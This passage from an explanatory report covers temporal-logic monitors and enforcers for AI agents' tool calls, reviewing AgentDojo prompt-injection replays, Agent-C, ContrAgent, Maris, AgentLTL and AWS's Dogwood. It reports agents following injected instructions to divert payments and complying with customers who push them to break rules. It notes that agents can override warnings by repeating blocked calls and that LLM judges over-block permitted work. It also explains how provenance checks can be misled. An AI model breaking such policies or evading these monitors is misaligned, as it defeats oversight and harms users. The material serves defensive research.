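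Matching words can also misclassify actions. An early version of the script looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it in "invite_user_to_slack". It therefore treated a Slack invitation as approval for everything the agent did afterwards. The script also mistook some read-only lookups for approvals or payments. Kekatos and colleagues corrected both errors after seeing their first results. The corrections raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent and lowered false alarms from 31.7 to 29.3 per cent.

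### Detection and false alarms

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs or records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The benign firing rate, which is the share of harmless runs on which at least one rule reports a violation, was 29.3 per cent. A monitor that blocked every reported action would therefore interrupt almost a third of legitimate tasks. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules suitable only for choosing runs for a person to review. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo's records, the detection rate ranged from 48.4 to 91.7 per cent and the benign firing rate from 16.7 to 34.8 per cent.

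The benign runs may not all be ordinary tasks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it also runs the attacker goals alone, as if the user had requested them. That makes 124 runs without an attack. The replay had 123 benign runs after excluding one with no tool calls, and the numbers match in every suite. About 27 of the "benign" runs are therefore probably requests like "send as much money as possible" to the attacker's account. If so, the benign firing rate on ordinary tasks is between 15 and 34 per cent, depending on how many of the 36 flagged runs are attacker goals.

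The attack labels aren't perfect either. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that AgentDojo counts some harmless outcomes as successful attacks, such as a calendar event with no other participants. Another AgentDojo check tests only whether the agent called a tool, not whether the call succeeded. The US AI Safety Institute's *agentdojo inspect*, a revised copy of the benchmark, leaves out some low-quality tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) finds the original recordings "of limited use on their own" for testing monitors, because successful attacks are few and unevenly spread across tasks.

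Early detection matters for preventing harm. In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, MonPoly reported a violation before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent, it first reported one at that call. But some early reports may concern the user's own task rather than the attack. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the attacker then diverted a second payment, a violation reported for the bill payment would count as an early warning of the attack.

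The rules did poorly on R-Judge because most of the unsafe records are harmful in what they say, for example by leaking private information or giving dangerous advice, and the type of tool call doesn't reveal this. Yuan and colleagues had asked language models to judge the records and scored their answers by F1, which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of alarms that are correct. GPT-4o scored 74 per cent, and random guessing scores 51. From the counts in the table, the five rules score about 34 per cent. On records involving planted instructions, GPT-4o caught 91.5 per cent of the unsafe ones but also flagged 58 per cent of the safe ones.

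### What the agreement of four monitors shows

Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC test with MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and their own reference program. All four flagged the same 347 chains. VeriMon's algorithm is proved correct and DejaVu works differently from MonPoly, so this agreement makes an error in evaluating the formula very unlikely.

The monitors' agreement doesn't show that their input was right. All four read events from the same script, so if the script labels a Slack invitation as an approval, all four receive the same error. They also agreed that chain 395 contains no violation. The formula has only a single "once" and no effective time limit, so the test didn't exercise the windows and "since" operators, which are harder to implement.

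The script also missed 136 chains. Kekatos and colleagues attribute all of these misses to final actions outside the five types, such as calendar changes and edits to spam rules, but chain 395 ends in a deletion, which one of the rules covers.

### Why the generic rules only detect risky types of action

No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so ◆ approved(a) is always false. Each rule then reports every action of its type, and a simple list of keywords would give the same results. The differences between the suites follow from this:

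| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, both attackers and ordinary users want to move money, so the rules flag almost everything. In travel, few attacks or ordinary tasks involve payments or sending data out.

Classifying the tools more accurately doesn't help. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand, and the script's main label was right for 47 of them. With the hand labels, detection rises to 79.9 per cent, but firing on benign runs also rises, to 43.9 per cent, because the script had missed risky actions in both kinds of run.

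The approvals are missing because each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, at the start. The agent then works alone, so the user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. A company might treat the opening request as approval for the actions requested in it, but the request is free text, so another program would have to extract the payee and amount.

Each STAC chain has several user messages, but only 3 of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. For comparison, the researchers searched 1,980 runs from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. It gives the agents a written policy that requires the customer's confirmation before certain changes, such as the return of an order.

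| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

So approvals do appear in agent records when the user has a chance to give them. However, 88.7 per cent of the τ-bench runs contain a change, and in about 700 of these the search found no approval before the change. Some of these agents may have broken the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a task without asking for confirmation, because the score depends only on the final database and the information given to the customer. In other runs, the search may have missed an approval that was worded unusually. A monitor that relied on this search would report a violation in both cases.

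The customers in τ-bench are also language models, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares their behaviour on this benchmark with people's. Real customers may confirm more or less often than simulated ones. τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well rules detect them. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the most useful new collection would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

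### Rules that use the data

AgentDojo does record the payees of transfers. A more precise rule for banking therefore allows a transfer only to an account that has appeared earlier in the trace as a sender or recipient:

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

This rule can distinguish between the two AgentDojo banking runs described earlier because only the supplier's account appears in the transaction history. A similar rule for office work allows emails only to addresses from the user's contacts, calendar or other structured records.

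| Suite | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| banking | any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| banking | only unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| office work | any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| office work | only unknown recipients | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule loses about an eighth of the detections but removes almost half of the false alarms. It may perform better than these figures show, because the six benign runs it still flags could include some of the nine banking requests that are really attacker goals.

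The fall from 44 to 24 per cent is a fall from 11 to 6 of only 25 benign banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 benign banking runs from different models and set-ups. The payee rule flagged 75 fewer of these than the generic rule and no additional ones, which they report as highly significant. However, the payee rule can only flag runs that the generic rule also flags, and the 700 runs repeat the same 25 tasks. False alarms fell by a much larger proportion than detections, which is stronger evidence for the payee rule.

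The gain is smaller when all the rules run together. Replacing the generic rules for payments and emails with the precise ones lowers benign firing across the four suites from 29.0 to 24.2 per cent, because the remaining generic rules still flag many of the same runs. Detection falls slightly, from 69.9 to 69.4 per cent.

### Trusting only the answers to lookups

A provenance check, which asks where a value came from, can be misled if it relies on text that nobody has authenticated. The repair is to accept a payee only if it comes from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued. If t identifies the lookup, the definition can be written as:

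known_payee(p) := ∃t. (result(t, p) ∧ ● lookup(t))

This is true at the moment the answer arrives, and the "once" in the payee rule keeps the payee known afterwards. A value that only looks like a tool call's result doesn't count, because no lookup precedes it.

In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, every attempt to mislead the repaired check failed. The repair didn't change how often the check detected attacks or fired on benign runs in either banking or office work, so tests on unaltered runs can't distinguish the sound version from the unsound one.

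The repair doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or take control of the tool that answers it. The definition also requires the answer to come directly after the lookup. If the agent issues several calls at once, another event may come between a lookup and its answer, and a legitimate payee would remain unknown. Replacing "previously" with "once" avoids this, provided every lookup has its own identifier.

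Kekatos and colleagues propose three more safeguards that they couldn't test on these records. These would require that a trusted contact existed before the session began, that an approval name the exact payee and amount, and that a new payee be explicitly confirmed.

### What the records would need

An audit of the three attack collections shows how often each kind of information is available:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
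|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| real timestamps | none | none | none |
| state before and after an action | none | none | none |

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after and trust domain. The trust domain records whether the data comes from a trusted source. They argue that recording these fields adds little overhead, because the software that runs the agent has all this information at the time of the call.

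For the invoice policy, a monitor could use the timestamp to check the 24-hour window and the recipient to identify the payee. The list has no field for the amount, so the object field would have to include it. The approval field would stay empty in a benchmark like AgentDojo.

### Time windows on invented logs

Because none of the attack collections has timestamps, the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with time windows. One rule requires consent within the 24 hours before data leaves the system:

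| Hour | Event | MonPoly's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | none |
| 12 | export | none |
| 48 | export | violation |
| 50 | consent | none |
| 60 | export | none |

The three exports are identical except for the age of the latest consent. Another rule requires an authorisation within the 8 hours before an action, and one more reports the third adjustment of a device within 6 hours. MonPoly gave the expected verdict each time. Kekatos and colleagues describe the consent rule as requiring consent "less than 24 h old", but their formula uses the window [0,24], which also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old.

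They also generated 1,400 artificial traces for seven rules, including cases just inside and just outside the rules' time windows, and MonPoly classified all of them correctly. These results confirm that the operators work as defined, but they don't show how often real agents break such rules or how many attacks the rules would catch.

### Catching mistakes when the model changes

Rules about order can also find ordinary faults, and the trace often contains all the information needed to do so. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) tests a small system of three agents, which handle greetings, farewells and questions about the weather. Its rules use Oroboro, a Python package for temporal expressions that counts steps instead of measuring elapsed time. One rule requires that, after control passes to the greeting agent, the next call is say_hello and the call after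 that returns control to the weather agent.

Every test run used the same two-line conversation. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs produced no violations. With a small version of Llama 3.2 in the greeting and farewell agents, three of ten runs broke a rule. In the failure described in detail, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself instead of the weather agent. The user still received the correct weather for New York, so a test of the final answer alone would have missed the fault.

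Ten runs of each set-up are too few to establish that the small model fails more often. If both set-ups were equally reliable, all three failures would still occur in the small model's runs about one time in ten. But each report identified a specific wrong call, which a developer can investigate without a large sample. The rules were easier to satisfy than the generic ones for AgentDojo, because the correct order of calls was known in advance and no approval had to be found. A developer still has to write such rules for each system, and they can't detect a wrong answer reached through the correct sequence of calls.

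## Can a monitor prevent a violation by a running agent?

A monitor can help prevent a violation only if it receives each action before the action takes effect and a program then acts on the monitor's verdict. Computer scientists call this enforcement, and the program that does it an enforcer.

The simplest enforcer halts the agent just before the first action that would break a rule. Fred B. Schneider showed in 2000 that this method enforces safety properties. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) adapts it to AI agents. On the invoice trace, such an enforcer would halt the agent at hour 30, just before the second payment to Acme.

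Halting an agent enforces only safety properties, because the decision to halt can depend only on the trace so far. No finite trace can violate a liveness property such as "every approved payment eventually goes out", since a pending payment could still go out later. Halting the agent would prevent the remaining payments from going out.

Enforcers cannot guarantee every safety property either. Under the receipt rule, the payment at hour 10 needs a receipt by hour 58. If none arrives, the violation happens once hour 58 passes, and an enforcer cannot stop time from passing. Halting the agent at hour 30 could even cause this violation if the agent was due to send the receipt at hour 40.

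### Blocking, causing and observing

More capable enforcers block a single action and let the agent continue, or perform a missing action themselves. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) classifies events by what the enforcer can do about them. It can prevent a suppressable event, bring about a causable event, and only take note of an event that is merely observable. The classification depends on the system and on how it connects to the enforcer. For the invoice agent, it might be:

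| Event | Who or what produces it | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| pay | the agent, through a payment tool | block it |
| receipt | the company's accounting software | cause it |
| approve, revoke | a manager | only observe it |

The invoice policy is enforceable because the enforcer can prevent violations by blocking payments. It can't prevent or undo the revocation at hour 33, but it records the revocation and blocks the payment to Birch at hour 35.

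In principle, an enforcer could also make a payment comply by adding the missing approval. The company must therefore not classify approvals as causable, or the enforcer could create one that no manager gave.

For the receipt rule, the enforcer instead has to issue a receipt if none has gone out by shortly before hour 58. It needs its own clock because there may be no new event to prompt it before the deadline. An ordinary monitor such as MonPoly reports the violation only after the deadline has passed, which is too late to prevent it. According to *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, enforcement tools for MFOTL already exist.

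If the supplier writes the receipts, the enforcer can't cause them, so it can guarantee the rule only by blocking every payment, since any payment might go without a receipt. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) excludes such solutions by requiring enforcement to be both sound and transparent. Enforcement is sound if the system never violates the policy while the enforcer is running, and transparent if the enforcer doesn't change the behaviour of a system that already complies. Blocking every payment is sound but not transparent. According to the paper, any reasonably expressive logic usually has formulas that no enforcer can enforce.

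Rules can also conflict, as the 48-hour payment deadline and the 72-hour cooling-off period do. The enforcer can't block a manager's approval of a payment, and once the manager has approved it, the enforcer can't satisfy both rules, even if it can both block and cause payments.

### Checking each call before it runs

The replay of recorded runs by Kekatos and colleagues involved no live agents. Other researchers have since tested enforcers on agents that were running.

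Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks tool calls as the model generates them. One of their rules for an online shop is that the agent must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. In MFOTL notation, leaving out some details, the rule is:

□ ∀o. (get_order(o) → ∃u. (owner(o, u) ∧ ◆ find_user(u)))

The trace doesn't show who owns an order. Agent-C gets this information from the shop's database, through functions that the tools' developers provide. It can therefore check facts that never appear as events.

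Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses Z3, an automated solver, to determine whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. No algorithm can answer this question for every first-order temporal formula, so Agent-C limits the solver to two minutes. It discards the call unless the solver finds that such a continuation exists.

If the model's token probabilities are available, Agent-C goes back to the start of the call and generates a different one. Commercial providers don't offer full access to these probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again.

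Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with AgentSpec, a rule-based enforcer, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent is following a policy written in English. Here are the results for the retail tasks:

| Model | Enforcement | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
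| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

The Agent-C paper also introduces 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 5 of them without enforcement and in none with Agent-C. In a similar case from τ-bench itself, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. The agent without Agent-C tried to make the refund, while the agent with it refused and passed the case to a human.

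Xiao and colleagues' enforcer, ContrAgent, uses contracts, which are rules that pair an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent. For instance, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee may be that the agent gives refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, ContrAgent reports the problem as a fault in the environment rather than in the agent.

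They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per domain:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
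| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the prompt stopped only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still stopped 98 per cent, because its verdicts don't depend on the agent's ability to follow instructions.

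However, the same contracts did much worse on recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models. They caught about 75 per cent of the 5,435 unsafe runs, and only 55 per cent of the sampled unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that their contracts don't cover. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 98 per cent in the live test, so the live result may depend on which tasks that test included. Two of the three authors are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

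### What 100 per cent conformance leaves out

Agent-C's perfect conformance follows from its design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C accepts. They then measure conformance against written rules of the same kind. The result is good evidence that the program works as intended, but it does not show that the agent is good in other respects.

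An agent that follows every rule may still fail at its job. GPT-5 with Agent-C followed every rule on the airline tasks but completed only 42.8 per cent of them. An agent that never calls a tool would also satisfy any rule about what must come before a call.

Conformance also depends on how events get into the trace. Some τ-bench rules require explicit confirmation from the customer, who gives it in ordinary text. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, to record that the customer agreed. Because the agent calls this tool itself, the trace contains the agent's claim that the customer agreed, and the run would still conform if the agent had misread the customer's answer.

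Agent-C can't force the agent to do anything either. Its language can express rules about what must happen after a call, such as closing a file after opening it. If the model ends the session with the file still open, Agent-C can only mark the run as ending in an error. The proof that whole runs follow the rules covers only runs that end without this error.

The rules apply to tool calls, not to what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could identify the customer correctly, open the right order and still give the wrong delivery date.

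Finally, a conformance score depends on which rules people write down. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, for tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 had no such tasks in any of the three domains. The main cause was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which it broke in 97 to 99 per cent of its otherwise successful runs. Without this rule, its scores in the three domains rose from zero to 59, 26 and 19 per cent. Breaking it is much less serious than sending a refund to the wrong account, but both count as violations.

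### What blocking did to task completion

Blocking need not make agents less useful. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, every model completed more tasks with Agent-C than without enforcement. Agent-C also had higher completion rates than the other enforcers in all but one comparison. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 38.7 per cent and Agent-C 35.8 per cent.

These gains are hard to interpret because a completed task counts only if the agent followed the rules. Without enforcement, 7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retail runs broke a rule and so counted as failures, even if the customer got what they wanted. With Agent-C, the completion rate rose by 4 percentage points, so the whole gain could come from tasks the agent had previously completed by breaking a rule.

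Xiao and colleagues' success measure has no such condition. By that measure, success was the same with and without ContrAgent in six of the seven domains and fell only in healthcare. Together, these results suggest that precise blocking interferes little with agents' work, but not that it improves it.

Imprecise blocking can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B completed 9.6 per cent of retail tasks, down from 25.5 per cent. In the SOPBench test, the second language model blocked so many permitted actions that success fell from 91 to 24 per cent.

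Enforcement also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

### Monitors and language-model judges

Language models make poor enforcers, perhaps partly because they struggle with rules about the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested this in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, using three simulated environments where agents delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out science experiments.

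The researchers compared two ways of finding rule violations in the agents' logs. In the first, a language model read the log and the rules in English and acted as a judge. In the second, a language model only labelled what happened at each step, such as "the agent delivered package 1", and an LTL monitor checked the order. The monitor with a small labelling model matched or outperformed the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests that the judges' main difficulty was combining events over time.

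The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues took the correct answers from the same monitor with perfect labels. The monitor's reasoning about order was therefore correct by definition, while the judge could lose points for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous English rule.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. It tested whether models could tell if event A was eventually followed by event B, using artificial logs of simple events, such as a red oval next to a deer. Smaller models started to make more mistakes when the gap between A and B reached about 10 steps, and with longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The best models remained accurate up to 1,000 steps on this rule but got worse on a more complex one. More rules, or more facts per step, also made the task harder.

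The models had to answer without tools. The frontier models in the first experiment included Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and newer models may do better. A monitor would still need less computation for this part of the work, and its answer doesn't depend on the length of the gap.

### What agents do after a refusal

When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs, they had to count a blocked task as failed, although a live agent might have found another way to finish it.

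Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, studied the reaction more directly. They gave seven models procedures that required between 2 and 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools. A procedure might involve listing some numbers, sending the even ones to one tool and combining the results with another. Each run received a compliance score:

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

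If a procedure has three rules with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the agent breaks the one with weight 2, the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

Each model ran under three conditions. The first had no enforcement. In the second, the enforcer blocked a forbidden call and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. In the third, the enforcer ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

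| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Stop after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five models. After a blocked call, the agents usually did something else instead of repeating it. Ending the run gave six models a lower score than warnings did, because the agent could no longer recover from its mistakes.

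With warnings, the agents followed the procedure more closely, but the share of correct final answers rose by only about 2 percentage points on average. Warnings also don't guarantee compliance, since an agent can override one by repeating the call.

An agent may also give up. ContrAgent's refusals include an explanation and, where possible, the next step, such as "call check_policy first". In the healthcare tasks, the agent received these messages and could try again, but sometimes didn't, which is why its success rate fell from 90 to 83 per cent.

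In most of these tests, the agent could correct the problem within the same session by first looking up a customer or calling another tool. The invoice agent would face a harder situation at hour 30, because it would need a new approval from a manager who might not reply until the next day. It should request the approval, do other work and return to the payment later, rather than split the payment into smaller amounts or look for another way to reach the bank. The tests provide little evidence about which of these an agent would do.

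Blocking at the wrong moment can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the invoice agent cancels a scheduled payment to Birch to replace it with a corrected one, and the enforcer blocks the replacement, Birch receives nothing. A better rule would require approval of the replacement before the agent cancels the original.

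### Acting before the agent makes a mistake

An enforcer that only blocks actions can't prevent a violation that occurs because the agent fails to take a required action. Alamdari and colleagues tested a monitor that estimates the risk of a future violation and intervenes early.

At each step, the monitor has the model generate several possible versions of the next few steps. It then counts how many of them break a rule. If three out of five do, the estimated risk is 60 per cent. When the risk exceeds a set threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

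- It generates five possible outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt, based on what the formula still requires.
- It replaces the output with one from a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules, and not to complete the task.

The monitor gets the reminder from formula progression. If the agent has paid Acme but has not sent a receipt, the remaining formula is "eventually, a receipt for Acme", which is easy to translate into English.

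The researchers ran each method 40 times in each environment, with a lookahead of three steps. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. They chose capable models that still broke rules fairly often, so the benefit may be smaller for stronger models.

Unlike blocking, this approach gives no guarantee, because the monitor may not sample the future that occurs. The sampled steps also leave out the environment's responses, so the monitor can't predict a violation that depends on, for example, an unexpected reply from a tool. Generating several futures at every step takes far more computation than looking up a row in a table. The method is therefore most useful for obligations that an enforcer can't carry out itself.

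### Training on the rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score to train a model. Because the score gives partial credit, a model can learn from a run that breaks only some of the rules. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 simple examples and tested it on the full benchmark:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance score | 0.562 | 0.775 |
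| Correct final answers | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Tool calls per run | 50.5 | 9.1 |

The share of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent on two kinds of procedure that were not in the training examples, so the model seems to have learned more than a few fixed sequences of calls.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the temporal rules, because the compliance score made up only half of the reward. The other half depended on getting the right answer and on how closely the run matched a reference solution. The experiment also involved only one model. A score of 0.775 is still far from full compliance, so an agent trained this way would need an enforcer for any rule it must never break.

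### Order or elapsed time

Most of these systems check the order of events but not the time between them:

| System | Data in rules | Time windows | Main responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | yes, including data from the tools | no | generates another call |
| AgentLTL | yes | no | warns the agent or ends the run |
| Alamdari and colleagues' monitor | no | no | chooses another output, reminds the agent or uses a substitute |
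| ContrAgent | yes, through fixed tests and counters | only as an extension outside its formal model | blocks, redirects or asks a human |
| Maris | yes | yes | blocks the action or hides data |

An enforcer without time windows would let through the payment to Acme at hour 30. Agent-C could avoid this by checking the approval's age if the company's approval system had a function that returned it. But that function would replace the time window, and somebody would have to write and test it separately.

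Maris is the only one of the five that uses MFOTL. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) built Maris into AG2 and LangGraph, two popular frameworks for multi-agent systems. Before an agent sends a message or calls a tool, Maris passes the action to MonPoly, which checks it against the policies.

One of their examples comes from healthcare. An agent may send messages to patients only if an agent has queried the patient database within the last hour. With timestamps in hours and most of the arguments left out, the rule is:

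□ ∀g. (outreach(g) → ◆[0,1] ∃c. query(c))

Here g is the agent that sends the messages and c is the condition the query searched for. An enforcer that checked only the order of events would accept a query from last week, even if patients' details had changed since.

Maris can also change an action instead of blocking it. If an agent sends patient records to a supervisor who isn't allowed to receive phone numbers, Maris replaces each one with "[REDACTED]" and delivers the rest. The supervisor can continue working, and the agent doesn't need another plan.

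To make this possible, Maris requires every message between agents to have a predefined type with named fields, such as a patient's first name and phone number, instead of free text. The monitor then receives exact events, whereas the script in the replay study had to infer their meaning from keywords. The drawback is that agents can't send a message that doesn't fit one of the predefined types. Hiding the phone field also doesn't protect the number if an agent can write it into another text field.

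Cui and colleagues tested Maris on healthcare, supply-chain and travel tasks, with policies about consent, up-to-date data and limits on sharing. They report that it reduced the attack success rate to zero, preserved the agents' task success and added an average delay of 4.87 per cent. They describe the enforcement as having provable guarantees, but nobody has proved that MonPoly's code is correct. VeriMon, whose algorithm has been proved correct, would support this claim better.

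## How does a commercial agent platform use this logic?

Maris is a research system, but a commercial platform also checks agents' tool calls against rules based on MFOTL. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for AI agents. Companies can use it in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents.

### Adding a history to Cedar

Dogwood extends Cedar, a language AWS developed for specifying who may do what. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a principal (the person or program making the request) on a resource. A request succeeds only if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every request against the company's Cedar policies before letting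 it through.

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it would treat the payments to Acme at hours 10 and 30 alike. A Dogwood policy can add a condition, marked `when temporal`, about earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, AWS defines these conditions over a subset of MFOTL. With timestamps in minutes, the main operators correspond as follows:

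| Dogwood | MFOTL |
|---|---|
| formerly within 1h φ | ◆[0,60] φ |
| φ since within 1h ψ | φ S[0,60] ψ |
| count, sum | CNT, SUM |

These operators all look back, and AgentCore requires a window for each condition. Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the temporal condition first and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field. Cedar then decides as usual, so existing Cedar policies still work.

### From a tool call to a decision

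Suppose a bank's agent can look up customers' balances and transfer money, and a policy allows transfers only to accounts that the agent has looked up in the last hour. At minute 0, the agent looks up a customer, and the tool returns account number 4410. At minute 2, the agent proposes a transfer of 500 to that account. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a walkthrough of the feature, describes the steps that follow:

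1. The request reaches the gateway with a session ID, which identifies the task or conversation it belongs to.
2. The policy engine retrieves the history of that session.
3. It evaluates each temporal condition and finds the lookup that returned 4410.
4. A permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, so the gateway allows the transfer.
5. After the tool makes the transfer, the gateway adds the result to the history.

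If the agent had invented the account number 9902, the engine would have found no matching lookup, and the gateway would have refused the transfer.

The history contains three kinds of event, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines:

| Event | When the gateway records it | Data it contains |
|---|---|---|
| request | when it authorises a call | the call's inputs |
| response | when the tool finishes successfully | the inputs and outputs |
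| error | when it denies a call or the tool fails | the inputs |

The returned account number appears only in the response to the lookup, so the policy must refer to that response. A second policy must permit the lookup. Otherwise, the gateway would deny the lookup and record an error, and no transfer could satisfy the condition. Policies can also refer to error events, as in an AWS example that forbids transfers for three minutes after the gateway has denied a balance lookup.

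### Three policies in MFOTL

With the names shortened, the policy about looked-up accounts is:

```
permit transfer_funds when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    get_account_balance::response{ output.accountId: context.input.toAccount }
}
```

Let transfer_req(x, a) stand for a request to transfer amount a to account x, and balance_resp(x) for a lookup that returned account x. In MFOTL, the policy is:

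□ ∀x. ∀a. (transfer_req(x, a) → ◆[0,60] balance_resp(x))

This stops the agent from paying an account number it made up, but an attacker could still persuade the agent to look up the wrong customer and then pay that customer.

The policy for single-use approvals permits a transfer if an approval came back within the last hour and no transfer has finished since. With transfer_resp(y, b) for a finished transfer and approval_resp for a finished approval, it is:

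□ ∀x. ∀a. (transfer_req(x, a) → ((¬∃y. ∃b. transfer_resp(y, b)) S[0,60] approval_resp))

The similar formula for the invoice agent, "no payment since the approval", failed because the current payment violated it. Dogwood avoids this by recording requests and responses separately. The current transfer has produced a request but no response, so it doesn't use up its own approval.

The third policy forbids any transfer that would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000 or more:

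□ ∀x. ∀a. ∀s. ((transfer_req(x, a) ∧ (s ← SUM(b) ◆[0,5] ((∃y. transfer_req(y, b)) ∧ tp(t)))) → s < 3000)

Here tp(t) gives the time-point's number, which keeps equal transfers from merging. The sum includes the current request, so if each transfer is 1,000, the gateway allows the first two and denies the third.

The cap is a forbid policy. The other two are permit policies, so their MFOTL versions are correct only if no other policy permits transfers. For example, another policy that permitted every transfer below 100 would allow small transfers without a lookup.

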